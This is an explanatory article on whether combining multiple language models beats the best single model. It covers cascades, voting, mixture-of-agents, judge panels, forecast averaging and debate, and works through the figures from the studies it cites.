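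The cascade did better, although it solves a different problem. Chen asked GPT-5-nano each question five times, measured how consistent its answers were, and sent the questions with less consistent answers to Claude Opus 4.8. At the list prices he gives, a million output tokens (word pieces) cost $0.40 from GPT-5-nano and $25 from Opus. GPT-5-nano's most common answer was right 74.8% of the time, and Opus was right 92.1% of the time.

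With a perfect check, only the cheap model's wrong answers would go to Opus. If these were a share s of all questions, and Opus were as accurate on them as on the rest, the cascade's accuracy would be 0.748 + 0.921s. This would match Opus alone at s = 18.8%, so a buyer could get the same accuracy while paying for Opus on fewer than one question in five. In practice, Opus will do somewhat worse on the questions the cheap model misses, because the two models' errors correlate.

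Chen's real check gave a wrong answer a lower score than a right one about 90% of the time. On questions not used to set the threshold, the cascade was 11.4 points more accurate than sending the same number of questions to Opus at random. When he degraded the check until it was barely better than chance, the cascade lost nearly all this advantage.

Chen claims that the cascade costs less than Opus alone, but only for accuracy targets up to Opus's own level. He doesn't show that the cascade can be more accurate than Opus, the best single model.

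### Several models, or one model several times

The simplest way to combine models is by majority vote. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from his 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote scored 10 points lower than the best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points lower on the easier mix. Most of these groups contained models of unequal quality, and two weaker models could outvote the strongest. Groups whose errors were less correlated seemed to do slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

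Merging might avoid this problem, because a model that reads the replies can choose a well-argued one over a popular one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged open-source models in layers and scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni. This result is weak evidence on whether merging gives more correct answers, because AlpacaEval measures a language model's preferences between pairs of replies to open-ended requests. GPT-4 Omni was also not in the mixture, so the comparison doesn't test the mixture against its own best member.

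Eight months later, *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) tested whether the mixture needed different models. Its alternative, Self-MoA, draws several replies from one strong model and merges them. Self-MoA beat the mixed version on many popular benchmarks, particularly when the models in the mixture differed in quality. Mixing models adds variety but also gives the merging model weaker replies to work from. The paper also identifies situations in which mixing could still help.

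If unequal quality is the problem, mixing should work better among models of similar accuracy. Chen tested this on MMLU-Pro with six models that scored between 74% and 86.5%, comparing three answers from different models with three from the best one. The mixed answers scored 2.7 points higher on average, and the gain ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points across 60 random divisions of the data.

The 60 repetitions use the same answers, so they are not 60 separate confirmations. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and could be chance. Another way of combining the answers gave a smaller gain on MMLU-Pro, and that gain could also be chance. Chen describes the benefit as supported in one setting but not yet established. Still, this comparison is fairer than most, because the combination and the single model had the same number of answers, and the single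 model was the best one, chosen in hindsight.

The models also had to be matched beforehand, which requires a graded set of questions. Someone who picks three well-known models without using such a set may end up with a group like Chen's average trio, which did worse than its best member.

### A panel that beat every judge in it

Scarinci and colleagues report one of the clearest wins for voting. The table shows the accuracy of panels of different sizes, drawn from seven models and three prompts, on 12,726 product descriptions. The averages cover all panels of each kind, and the last column gives the accuracy of the best panel, chosen in hindsight.

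| Panel | Judges | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% | 92.1% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% | 92.9% |
| Three models, one prompt | 3 | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| Three models, three prompts | 9 | 93.7% | 94.5% |
| Seven models, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% | only one such panel |

The full panel scored 3.1 points higher than the best single judge. An average trio of different models did slightly worse than the best judge alone, and the best trio beat the best model run with three prompts by only half a point, so most of the gain required a large panel. The study did not test a panel of 21 answers from the best model, which would have compared the two approaches using the same number of answers.

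All 267,246 judgements cost $290.50, or about 2.3 cents per product. At that price, a buyer checking a catalogue may not mind using more models than necessary.

The answer key is biased towards the panel, however, because the researchers accepted 88.9% of the labels on the grounds that the panel agreed with them. The panel could not be marked wrong on any of these. From their audit, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 2.37% of the accepted labels are wrong, or 2.1% of the whole set. With a corrected key, the panel would lose about 2.1 points. The best judge might lose less, because it may have correctly disagreed with the panel on some of the mislabelled products. If it was right on half of them and agreed with the panel on the other half, its score would not change, and the panel's lead would shrink from 3.1 points to about 1.

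The panel was also more accurate when more of its judges agreed. It was right 65.1% of the time when fewer than half of them agreed on a label, and 98.8% of the time when more than 85% did. These figures have the same bias, but the audit supports the pattern, since the expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous verdicts and 12 of the 300 others. Unanimity was less reliable in Kohli's panel, which was wrong on about one in eleven of its unanimous answers, so the reliability of unanimity depends on the task.

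### Protection against picking the wrong model

A combination can also be worthwhile when it only matches the best model, if the user couldn't have known which model that would be. For example, in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models act as doctors and discuss a case. A fourth model supervised, ended the discussion and wrote a merged final list of diagnoses. Because the models discuss the case, this method has something in common with debate.

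The researchers compared teams of three identical models with a mixed team of OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three of the tests (MME, HMS and LIRICAL) cover rare diseases, and DiagnosisArena uses difficult case reports from medical journals. The table converts the researchers' percentages into the number of cases in which the first diagnosis listed was right.

| | MME (40) | HMS (88) | LIRICAL (370) | DiagnosisArena (165) | Total (663) |
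|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 4 | 38 | 106 | 53 | 201 |
| Gemini alone | 12 | 42 | 134 | 33 | 221 |
| Claude alone | 1 | 35 | 109 | 32 | 177 |
| Team of o4-mini | 6 | 42 | 112 | 59 | 219 |
| Team of Gemini | 14 | 38 | 125 | 56 | 233 |
| Team of Claude | 14 | 38 | 118 | 54 | 224 |
| Mixed team | 16 | 45 | 132 | 60 | 253 |

The mixed team has the highest total, but the differences on each test are small enough that they could easily be due to chance. It beat the best team of identical models by two cases on MME and by one on DiagnosisArena, and did slightly worse than Gemini alone on LIRICAL.

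The total is more informative. The mixed team got 253 cases right, 12 more than using the best single model for each test. Using Gemini throughout would have got 221, and 27 of the 32 missing cases come from DiagnosisArena, where Gemini alone did badly. Most of the mixed team's advantage over a fixed choice of model therefore came from the test where that model was weak. The best team of identical models, which used Gemini, got 233, so 12 of the 32 extra cases came from working as a team and 20 from mixing models.

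The supervisor complicates this reading because it was always o4-mini in the main experiment. On DiagnosisArena, Gemini and Claude each got about 33 cases right alone. Teams of either model got about 55 right under o4-mini, which got 53 by itself, so the supervisor may have supplied many of those diagnoses. To check, Yuan and colleagues also used Gemini and Claude as supervisors on MME, which has only 40 cases. The mixed team still came first, with 40% to 42.5% right under all three supervisors, while no other team exceeded 35%.

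They also used o4-mini to grade the diagnoses. A separate program that matches disease names gave lower scores but still ranked the mixed team first on all three rare-disease sets. There was no plain vote among the same three models for comparison, so it is unclear how much the conversation contributed. All three models date from 2025.

### Reading the answers before choosing

A router has to choose a model before any of them has answered, so it has less information than a rule applied after they answer, which can use details including how the answers differ and how each model reached its own.

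Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a program to do this for three small open models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The program uses the similarity between the answers, each model's stated confidence, the Mistral model's rating of how coherent each answer's reasoning is, and each model's accuracy on the training questions. Averaged over four tests, the best version beat the strongest of the three models by 4.6 points and a majority vote on the same answers by 8.1, so the majority vote was 3.5 points worse than the strongest model.

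The models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, and their differences may be easier to detect. The final comparison used only 200 questions per test, so each test score is uncertain by roughly six points either way. Kallem also needed 800 graded questions per test for training and validation, which many users don't have.

The best-known success of this kind needed no training. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system for solving visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses.

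For each puzzle, the system produces up to 29 candidate answers: 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Some candidates come from a text version of the puzzle, some from an image, and some from a program that the model writes to transform the grid. If the first eight candidates largely agree, the system stops there to save money. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates with their reasoning, and each names a first choice, worth two points, and a second choice, worth one. The two grids with the most points become the guesses.

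On 3 February 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, announced a verified score of 72.9% for the system, at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle. The system therefore scored 20 percentage points higher for about 20 times the price. OpenAI's more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle.

Land's own run on a public set of 167 test grids shows where the system succeeded and failed.

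| | Grids | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one candidate right | 144 | 86.2% |
| Solved by the full system | 128 | 76.6% |
| Solved by taking the two most common answers | 120 | 71.9% |

The judges chose a correct answer on seven more grids than a vote would have. On one of these, 12 candidates gave the same wrong answer, eight gave another wrong answer, and only one was right. The judges identified that the candidates differed only in how they treated the edge of the grid, and used their two guesses to cover both possibilities. But on 17 grids they rejected a correct candidate, often because they favored the majority answer.

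The remaining extra grid was beyond the ceiling because none of the candidates was right. The judges solved it by combining parts of several candidates. They tried this 17 times in the whole run, and it solved only that one additional grid.

It is unclear how much of the system's success came from using different developers' models. GPT-5.2 produced nearly three quarters of the candidates and did all the judging. Land also tried a mixed group of judges, but three copies of GPT-5.2 did better. He reports that Claude was the only model to solve several puzzles from text and that Gemini and GPT-5.2 complemented each other on images, but he gives no counts by developer. He dropped Claude's programs because they solved little that the others had not.

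Land also gives counts by type of input. Of the 130 grids that received all 29 candidates, seven were solved only with programs, six only with images and two only with text. A user can therefore get some of the variety they might seek from another developer by giving the same model the same question in another form. Land did not rerun the system with GPT-5.2 alone, partly because each full run cost about $2,400.

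The lead also lasted only days before Google announced a score of 84.6% for an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, its system for long reasoning. Land expects the gap between such combinations and their best member to narrow as models improve, and notes that newer single models had already closed part of it at a fraction of the cost.

### Testing a "model council"

Products described as "model councils" send a user's question to models from several developers and present a combined answer. None of the studies discussed here tests such a product. The closest comparisons use different models, different rules for combining answers and mostly exam-style questions, so the gains and losses they report may not apply to these products.

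A buyer can roughly estimate the most a product that combines models could add by running the individual models on past questions whose answers are now known. Suppose the best single model gets 170 of 200 right, and all the models miss the same 10 of the other 30. A product that picks one of the models' answers could then get at most 20 more questions right, a gain of 10 percentage points. If that gain would not justify the price, the buyer does not need to test the product.

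If it would, the buyer should choose the single model on half of the questions and compare it with the product on the other half, so that neither benefits from hindsight. The single model should answer each question as many times as the product's price allows, then select an answer by vote. A product that writes a new answer can in principle exceed the ceiling, so it needs this second test even if the first shows little room for improvement.

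## Averaging forecasts from several models

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues asked twelve language models for probabilities on 31 yes/no questions from a live forecasting tournament. The median of the twelve forecasts did not differ significantly in accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people, but with only 31 questions, the test could have missed a sizeable difference. Douven (2026) notes in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the experiment also didn't test whether a better rule for combining forecasts could beat the best individual model. Later studies have compared averages with the best model, and their results conflict.

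### Why probabilities average well

Probabilities can be averaged, so errors in opposite directions can offset each other. If one model's forecast is ten percentage points too high and another's is ten points too low, their average is exactly right. A rule for combining answers such as "Paris" and "Lyon" has to pick one, because there is nothing halfway between them.

A vote also discards how confident each model is. Suppose three models give an event probabilities of 55%, 55% and 5%. A vote returns yes because two of the probabilities are above 50%, but the average is 38% because the third model is much more confident than the others. If the event doesn't happen, the averaged forecast has a squared error of 0.15, while the three models' individual squared errors average 0.20.

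By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, an averaged forecast's Brier score is also never worse than the mean of the individual models' scores, though it can be worse than the best model's.

### Ways to pool a set of forecasts

Suppose five models give an event probabilities of 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 99%. The usual pooling rules turn these into quite different forecasts.

| Rule | What it does | Result |
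|---|---|---|
| Mean | Adds the forecasts and divides by five | 65.8% |
| Median | Takes the middle forecast | 60.0% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, then averages the rest | 63.3% |
| Log-odds pooling | Averages the logarithms of the odds, then converts back | 76.8% |
| Learned weights | Counts models according to their record, here half the weight on the 80% forecast and an eighth on each of the others | 71.1% |
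| Extremized mean | Moves the mean away from 50%, here by squaring its odds | 78.7% |

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so the five forecasts correspond to odds of 2/3, 1, 3/2, 4 and 99. Averaging their logarithms is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the fifth root. The product is 396 and its fifth root is 3.31, which converts back to a probability of 3.31/4.31, or 76.8%.

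Log-odds pooling is very sensitive to forecasts near 0% or 100%. If the most confident model's forecast rose from 99% to 99.9%, the pooled forecast would rise from 77% to 84%. The mean would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points, and the median wouldn't change. This sensitivity makes the pooled forecast more accurate when a model's near-certainty is justified, but less accurate when the model is overconfident.

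The rule for combining forecasts made almost no difference in *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced an ongoing test of AI forecasts of real events. With forecasts from the three best models, the median and trimmed mean scored 0.197 and two kinds of geometric mean scored 0.194 (lower is better), with margins of error of about 0.024. The rule mattered more in Douven's test, where the models were often confidently wrong. For ten cloud-hosted models on 94 questions, the mean scored 0.312, the median 0.343 and log-odds pooling 0.360. All three did worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.250.

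### When an average is too cautious

An average can be too close to 50% even if every forecast in it is reasonable. Suppose an event initially has a 50% chance of happening, and two models each use a different, independent piece of evidence that doubles its odds. Each model forecasts 67%, so the average is also 67%. But someone with both pieces of evidence would double the odds twice and forecast 80%.

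Extremizing corrects for this by raising the odds of the average to a power greater than 1. A power of 2 turns the 67% into 80%. But if both models had read the same article, there would be only one piece of evidence, and 67% would be right. The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Peng and colleagues trace this point to Satopää and colleagues (2016).

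The individual forecasts may also be too cautious. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe models that give 60% to events that should get about 85%, or stop at 95% when the outcome is already certain. They suspect preference training causes this. They correct it with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past forecasts and outcomes and uses the curve to adjust new forecasts. They show that this method is mathematically related to extremizing.

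Other models are overconfident. *FORECASTGYM* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) found that events to which Claude Sonnet 5 gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time. Extremizing would push those forecasts even closer to zero. Before extremizing, a user needs a record of past forecasts to see whether the average tends to be overconfident or underconfident.

### Which models to include

Aitchison and colleagues tested which models should supply the forecasts when each question gets only five. They used 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 tournament for AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting website. One question was whether the messaging company Discord would announce plans for a stock-market listing before July. The five models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b given extra training on forecasting questions.

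They scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among these models, with at most three from any one. The best division took two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. They then removed each model in turn and looked for the best division without it. Removing Grok made the best score about 1.7 points worse. Grok was only third best alone, but its forecasts were the least correlated with the others'. Removing the specially trained model made the best score about 0.6 points worse. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini made it less than 0.1 points worse, because the two gave similar forecasts and could replace each other.

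The points come from a logarithmic score, 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right outcome scores 100. A gain of 1.7 points is like giving the right outcome 81% instead of 80% on every question.

Even this small gain may not recur on new questions, because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best division on the same 113 questions they used to score it. They also give no confidence intervals. They consider the ranking of the models' contributions robust and the exact sizes only indicative, but without intervals the ranking is also uncertain. All four researchers work for Mantic, a British start-up that builds AI forecasters.

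The design also favours mixtures. The limit of three forecasts per model rules out taking all five from the best one. As the formula is written, each model also contributes the average of its three runs, regardless of how many of the five forecasts it is assigned. The winning mixture of four models therefore draws on twelve forecasts, while a mixture of two draws on six. Some of the winning mixture's advantage may come from averaging more runs.

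Adding models usually made the combined forecast worse in a contest where the models were less evenly matched. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had 20 models predict which of 30 projects on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter would raise the most money. Each model compared every project with every other in both orders, and projects were ranked by how many comparisons they won. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

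| Forecaster | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |
| The three best models | about 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best human expert | 0.67 |

Every ensemble of three or more models scored lower than Gemini alone. Gemini with GPT-5 Mini was the only pair to beat its better member, and the gain of 0.03 was not statistically significant. With so many possible pairs, one could easily score slightly higher by chance. The human expert scored 0.45 alone, and giving the expert the same weight as Gemini lowered the combined score.

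These ensembles combined rankings rather than probabilities. Csaszar and colleagues rescaled each model's win counts to the same average and spread, then added the rescaled counts across models. The identity for squared errors doesn't apply to rankings, so the three best models combined could score slightly below each of the three. Three other ways of combining the rankings gave similar results.

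### Learning the weights

Unequal weights should stop weaker models from dragging down a good one, if the right weights can be estimated from past questions. Peng and colleagues tested this on 70 forecasters from ForecastBench, which they arranged in 16 overlapping groups so that all the forecasters in a group had answered the same questions. In each group, they compared every pair of weaker forecasters with the strongest one. They learned the weights on half of the questions and scored the results on the other half.

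| Rule | Groups where some pair matched or beat the strongest | Pairs that did so, out of 1,121 | Pairs at least as good as both their members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with learned weights | 11 of 16 | 315 (28%) | 96% |
| Plain mean | 8 of 16 | 70 (6%) | 66% |
| Log-odds pooling with learned weights | 8 of 16 | 84 (7%) | 91% |
| Plain log-odds pooling | 8 of 16 | 52 (5%) | 61% |

A plain mean of two models' forecasts did worse than the better model alone in a third of the pairs. Learning the weights reduced that share to 4%.

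The 11 successful groups are weaker evidence. Peng and colleagues fixed the weights before looking at the test outcomes, but they used those outcomes to find the pairs that won. In a group of 18 forecasters, the 17 weaker ones form 136 pairs. With that many, one pair may beat the strongest forecaster by luck, and a user could not know beforehand which pair would win. The strongest forecaster was also chosen in hindsight, which makes it harder to beat, but there were far more pairs to choose from than single forecasters.

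A pair picked at random from the 1,121 would have matched the strongest forecaster 28% of the time. Picking the pair that scored best on the training questions would probably work better, and it would be a fairer test.

The learned weights didn't have to add up to 1, so they could shift the combined forecast as well as balance the two. Weights of 0.4 and 0.4, for example, turn two forecasts of 50% into 40%. A pair could therefore correct a general tendency to overestimate the chance of yes, while the strongest single forecaster got no such correction. Peng and colleagues ran a control for this and report that recalibrating single forecasters does not generally explain the gains.

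Their main test also divided the questions at random, so closely related questions could end up in both halves. This probably matters little because there are only two weights to learn. But a user would have to learn the weights from past questions and apply them to future ones, which a random division doesn't test. Both models in a pair could also come from the same developer, since GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini count as different forecasters. The result is therefore better evidence about combining forecasts than about mixing developers.

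Learned weights worked best on finance questions, where even the strongest forecasters did poorly. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.210 to 0.247, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. On politics questions, the strongest forecasters scored between 0.075 and 0.111, which left much less room for a combination to improve.

### Gains from retreating to 50%

A learned rule can beat every model in a pool simply by relying only weakly on each of them. Douven asked 15 models about events on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on what will happen. The models could not search for information. He trained two rules on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 whose outcomes came after all the models' training data ended.

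| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Small neural network | 0.264 |
| Mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

Logistic regression multiplies each forecast by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Both logistic regression and the neural network beat every individual model. But the network did worse than always answering 50%, which requires no knowledge of the events, so all 15 models did too.

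The regression also beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions. Its lower score must come from avoiding large errors on a minority of them, as expected from a rule that keeps its forecasts near 50%. Douven also found a much simpler formula that scored 0.243 on these questions, although he had used some of them to find it. It subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's and treats the difference as the log-odds of the event. Its forecasts therefore always fall between 27% and 73%, and they are exactly 50% whenever the two models agree.

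Douven attributes the gain to differences between the models' errors, and some of his results support this. The regression gave larger weights to models whose errors were less correlated with the others', while a model's own accuracy was almost unrelated to its weight. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the regression also gave the higher probability to the one that happened 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain mean. But nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of them lowered the combined forecast. Because the regression was trained on only 160 questions, these weights may not work as well on new questions.

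Some models may also have seen the outcomes of the older questions during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its training data ended, and for 44% of the later ones. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second among the 15 models on the original 208 questions but ninth on the 94 without this problem. Choosing the best single forecaster from past questions can therefore favor a model that saw the outcomes, so the questions should all have resolved after the models' training data ended.

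### When all the models read the same news

Models that can search usually forecast better, but if they all read the same pages, they will miss the same facts. Tao and colleagues recorded what search services returned for questions that were still open on Polymarket and Kalshi, prediction markets where traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. The price of a contract therefore works as a forecast. After the outcomes were known, Tao and colleagues gave four models from 2026 the same recorded results from one service, with the market prices removed. The table shows Brier scores for the last forecast on each of 144 questions from September 2026.

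| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 |
| Mean of the four | 0.219 |
| Median of the four | 0.215 |
| Market price | 0.176 |

The mean forecast did about as well as the best model. The median did slightly better, but a lead of 0.002 is too small to mean much on 144 questions. Both did much worse than the market.

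One reason is that the search results lacked facts that traders had. For one album, every search service returned predictions of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while market prices implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. Averaging forecasts from four models can't correct an error if all four rely on the same wrong number.

To find out how common this was, Tao and colleagues had Gemini examine 111 forecasts that did much worse than the market. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. Gemini had access to the outcomes when it made these judgements, so it may have overestimated how easy the missing facts were to find.

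Changing the search service changed Gemini's score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of the four models differed by 0.027. A user who already has one good model may therefore gain more from a second source of news than from a model from a second developer. Tao and colleagues suggest pooling the search services, but they did not test this.

Alur and colleagues at Bridgewater AIA Labs built a forecasting system that gets its variety from separate searches. Several copies of a language model each research a question independently and give a probability. Single runs were unstable because a copy might overlook an important fact or start from the wrong base rate (how often similar events happen). A plain mean of many runs was much more reliable, and many elaborate rules for combining the forecasts did no better.

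One method that failed was having a model read all the forecasts and decide on a final one. This was substantially less accurate than the mean, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. It worked better to have a supervising model look for points on which the agents disagree, run new searches to settle them and then give a probability. The supervisor can therefore add facts that none of the agents had found, which no pooling rule can do.

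With this method and Platt scaling, the system's accuracy on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. This is good evidence for averaging and for checking disagreements, but not for mixing developers, because the faults that the averaging corrects also occur between runs of the same model.

### Why the results conflict

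The studies that compare combinations with single models differ in several ways at once.

| Study | How equal the members were | Weights | What the models knew | Result against the best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aitchison and colleagues | Within a few points | Chosen on the test questions | Research prepared in advance | Slightly better |
| Douven | All worse than answering 50% | Learned from older questions | Only their training data | Better |
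| Tao and colleagues | Three level, one behind | Equal | Identical search results | About level |
| Csaszar and colleagues | Very unequal | Equal | Identical project summaries | Worse, except for one pair |

Peng and colleagues set a different test, since their pairs had to beat a forecaster outside the pair.

The figures from Tao and colleagues show why equal skill matters. Their four models had an average Brier score of 0.225, which was 0.008 worse than the best model's score. The spread of their forecasts offset about 0.006 of this difference, so the mean forecast still scored slightly worse than the best model. Without Claude Sonnet 5, the other three would have averaged only about 0.001 worse than the best, and even a very small spread would have put their mean forecast ahead.

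The four models made similar forecasts. A spread of 0.006 means that a typical forecast was only about eight percentage points from the mean of the four. Identical search results are a likely reason, but models also share many errors when they answer from memory. A direct test would be to give the same four models different search services and see whether their average improves.

Learned weights help when some models are better than others and there are enough past questions to learn from. Peng and colleagues had at least 500 training questions to fit two weights, while Douven had 160 to fit fifteen. Most people who use several models have no record of past questions like this, so a plain mean or median of models with similar scores is safer for them.

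Hindsight also affects these comparisons. Aitchison and colleagues chose their winning mixture after seeing the outcomes, while the other studies in the table chose the best single model after seeing them. In the test by Tao and colleagues, averaging would have helped a user who had chosen Claude Sonnet 5 beforehand, but it would have made almost no improvement for a user who had chosen any of the other three models.

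On Kickstarter projects, choosing a single model in advance would have worked fairly well. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated their test on 26 new projects, the models' rankings in the two tests correlated at 0.54, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the best. Someone who chose Gemini after the first test would have had a strong forecaster in the second, though not necessarily the best one.

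### Adding a market price

If a prediction market covers the question, a user can add its price to the average as another forecast. The price already combines the views of many traders, some of whom use language models.

Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market. Its forecasts were slightly less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. The forecasts must therefore have contained some information that the price didn't yet reflect.

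Tao and colleagues found no such gain. The market scored 0.176, and the mean of their four models scored 0.219. An equal blend of the two scored 0.189, and a blend that gave the models a fifth of the weight scored 0.179.

Their figures also show that a smaller weight would not have helped. If the models get weight w and the market 1 − w, the identity gives the blend's score as

0.176 + w(0.219 − 0.176) − w(1 − w)D

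where D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. The second term is the cost of relying on a weaker forecaster, and the third is the benefit of the disagreement. The score of the equal blend implies that D is about 0.034. For a very small w, the cost is about 0.043w and the benefit about 0.034w, so even a little weight on the models makes the blend worse. The models would have had to disagree with the market more, or be more accurate, to add anything.

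The two studies' results may differ because the agents in Alur and colleagues' system could follow up on what their searches found, while the four models in the other study had to work with fixed search results. This is only a guess, because the questions and markets also differed.

### Who won the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal tournament in which people and programs forecast the same events. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

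The winner was a bot built by Jeffrey Liang, and the article doesn't say whether it uses one model or several, so the result can't be counted as a win for combining models. The article says that some of the best systems use models from different firms, which investigate parts of a question and debate the answer. Liang estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Hindustan Times says it is unclear whether the start-ups' extra techniques give AI systems their edge.

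Even if the bot combines models, one win wouldn't show that combining them was the reason. The Cup rewards forecasters for staying close to the truth for as long as possible, so a program that updates its forecasts around the clock has an advantage over people who have other work to do. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. Its author works with Preseen, one of the start-ups that entered, and so had a reason to give the results more weight.

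## Whether debate adds anything to a vote

A vote uses only each model's final answer. In a debate, the models read one another's reasoning and can change their answers before the vote. The case for debate is that a model can recognise a sound argument it did not find itself. If so, one model with the right answer and a good argument could persuade two wrong models that would otherwise have outvoted it.

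### How a debate runs

Du and colleagues introduced the standard procedure in 2023.

1. Each model answers the question alone.
2. Each model receives the others' replies together with its own, and answers again.
3. The models repeat the second step for a set number of rounds.
4. A program takes a majority vote on the last answers.

Du and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better in debate than alone on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. The debaters were copies of one model, so their answers differed only because a model generates text partly at random.

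If a debate that ends in a vote beats a single model, the gain may come from the vote rather than the discussion. To tell whether the discussion helped, researchers need to compare the debate's final answer with a vote on the debaters' first answers. They also need to compare it with a vote on as many independent answers as the debate has replies, because collecting more answers might help as much as discussing them.

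### Five copies, seven tests

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made the first of these comparisons. Five copies of a model answered each question and then revised their answers over two, three or five rounds. The seven tests covered arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), professional medicine, formal logic, common-sense questions, choosing the most likely continuation of a text, and choosing the better of two replies to a user. The table gives average accuracy across the seven tests, using the number of rounds that worked best for each kind of debate.

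| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, each copy reads all the others | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, each copy reads only some of the others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate through a central copy that merges the replies | 66.7% | 60.9% |
| Vote on the five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote did best with both models, although it used five replies and even the shortest debate used fifteen. Choosing the number of rounds in hindsight also favoured the debates.

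With Qwen, however, the vote's whole lead came from the two mathematics tests. The vote scored 99% on arithmetic and 94% on GSM8K, while the best kind of debate scored 76% and 89%. On the other five tests, the same kind of debate matched or slightly beat the vote, by 1.3 points on average. With Llama, the vote beat the best kind of debate on six of the seven tests.

In two smaller checks on stronger models, debate made little difference. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote and the best debate scored within half a point of each other on both tests. With three copies of GPT-4, one round of revision changed the score by at most a point on each of four tests.

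### Why the expected belief stays constant

Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, debate should not make a model more likely to be right. In their mathematical model, each debater has a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total count. When a debater reads a reply, it adds one to the count for that reply's answer.

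Suppose a debater has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Its belief in the right answer, meaning the probability that it gives that answer, is 3/5, or 0.6. It then hears from one peer with the same belief. With probability 0.6, the peer gives the right answer and the debater's belief rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4, the peer gives the wrong answer and the belief falls to 3/6. The expected belief afterwards is

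0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

The same holds for any counts. If a debater's counts add up to s and its belief is p, its count for the right answer is ps. If it reads m replies and each is right with probability p, it expects to add mp to that count. Its expected belief is then

(ps + mp) / (s + m) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Any single debate can still move towards the right answer or away from it, but over many questions the movements cancel out.

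The theorem is about each debater's belief, and the final vote can get slightly worse even while that belief stays constant. Take three debaters that each have counts of 3 and 2. A majority of their first answers is right 64.8% of the time. After each debater reads all three answers, including its own, and votes again, the majority is right 64.2% of the time. The second vote is worse because the same first answers have influenced all three debaters, so their errors cancel out less.

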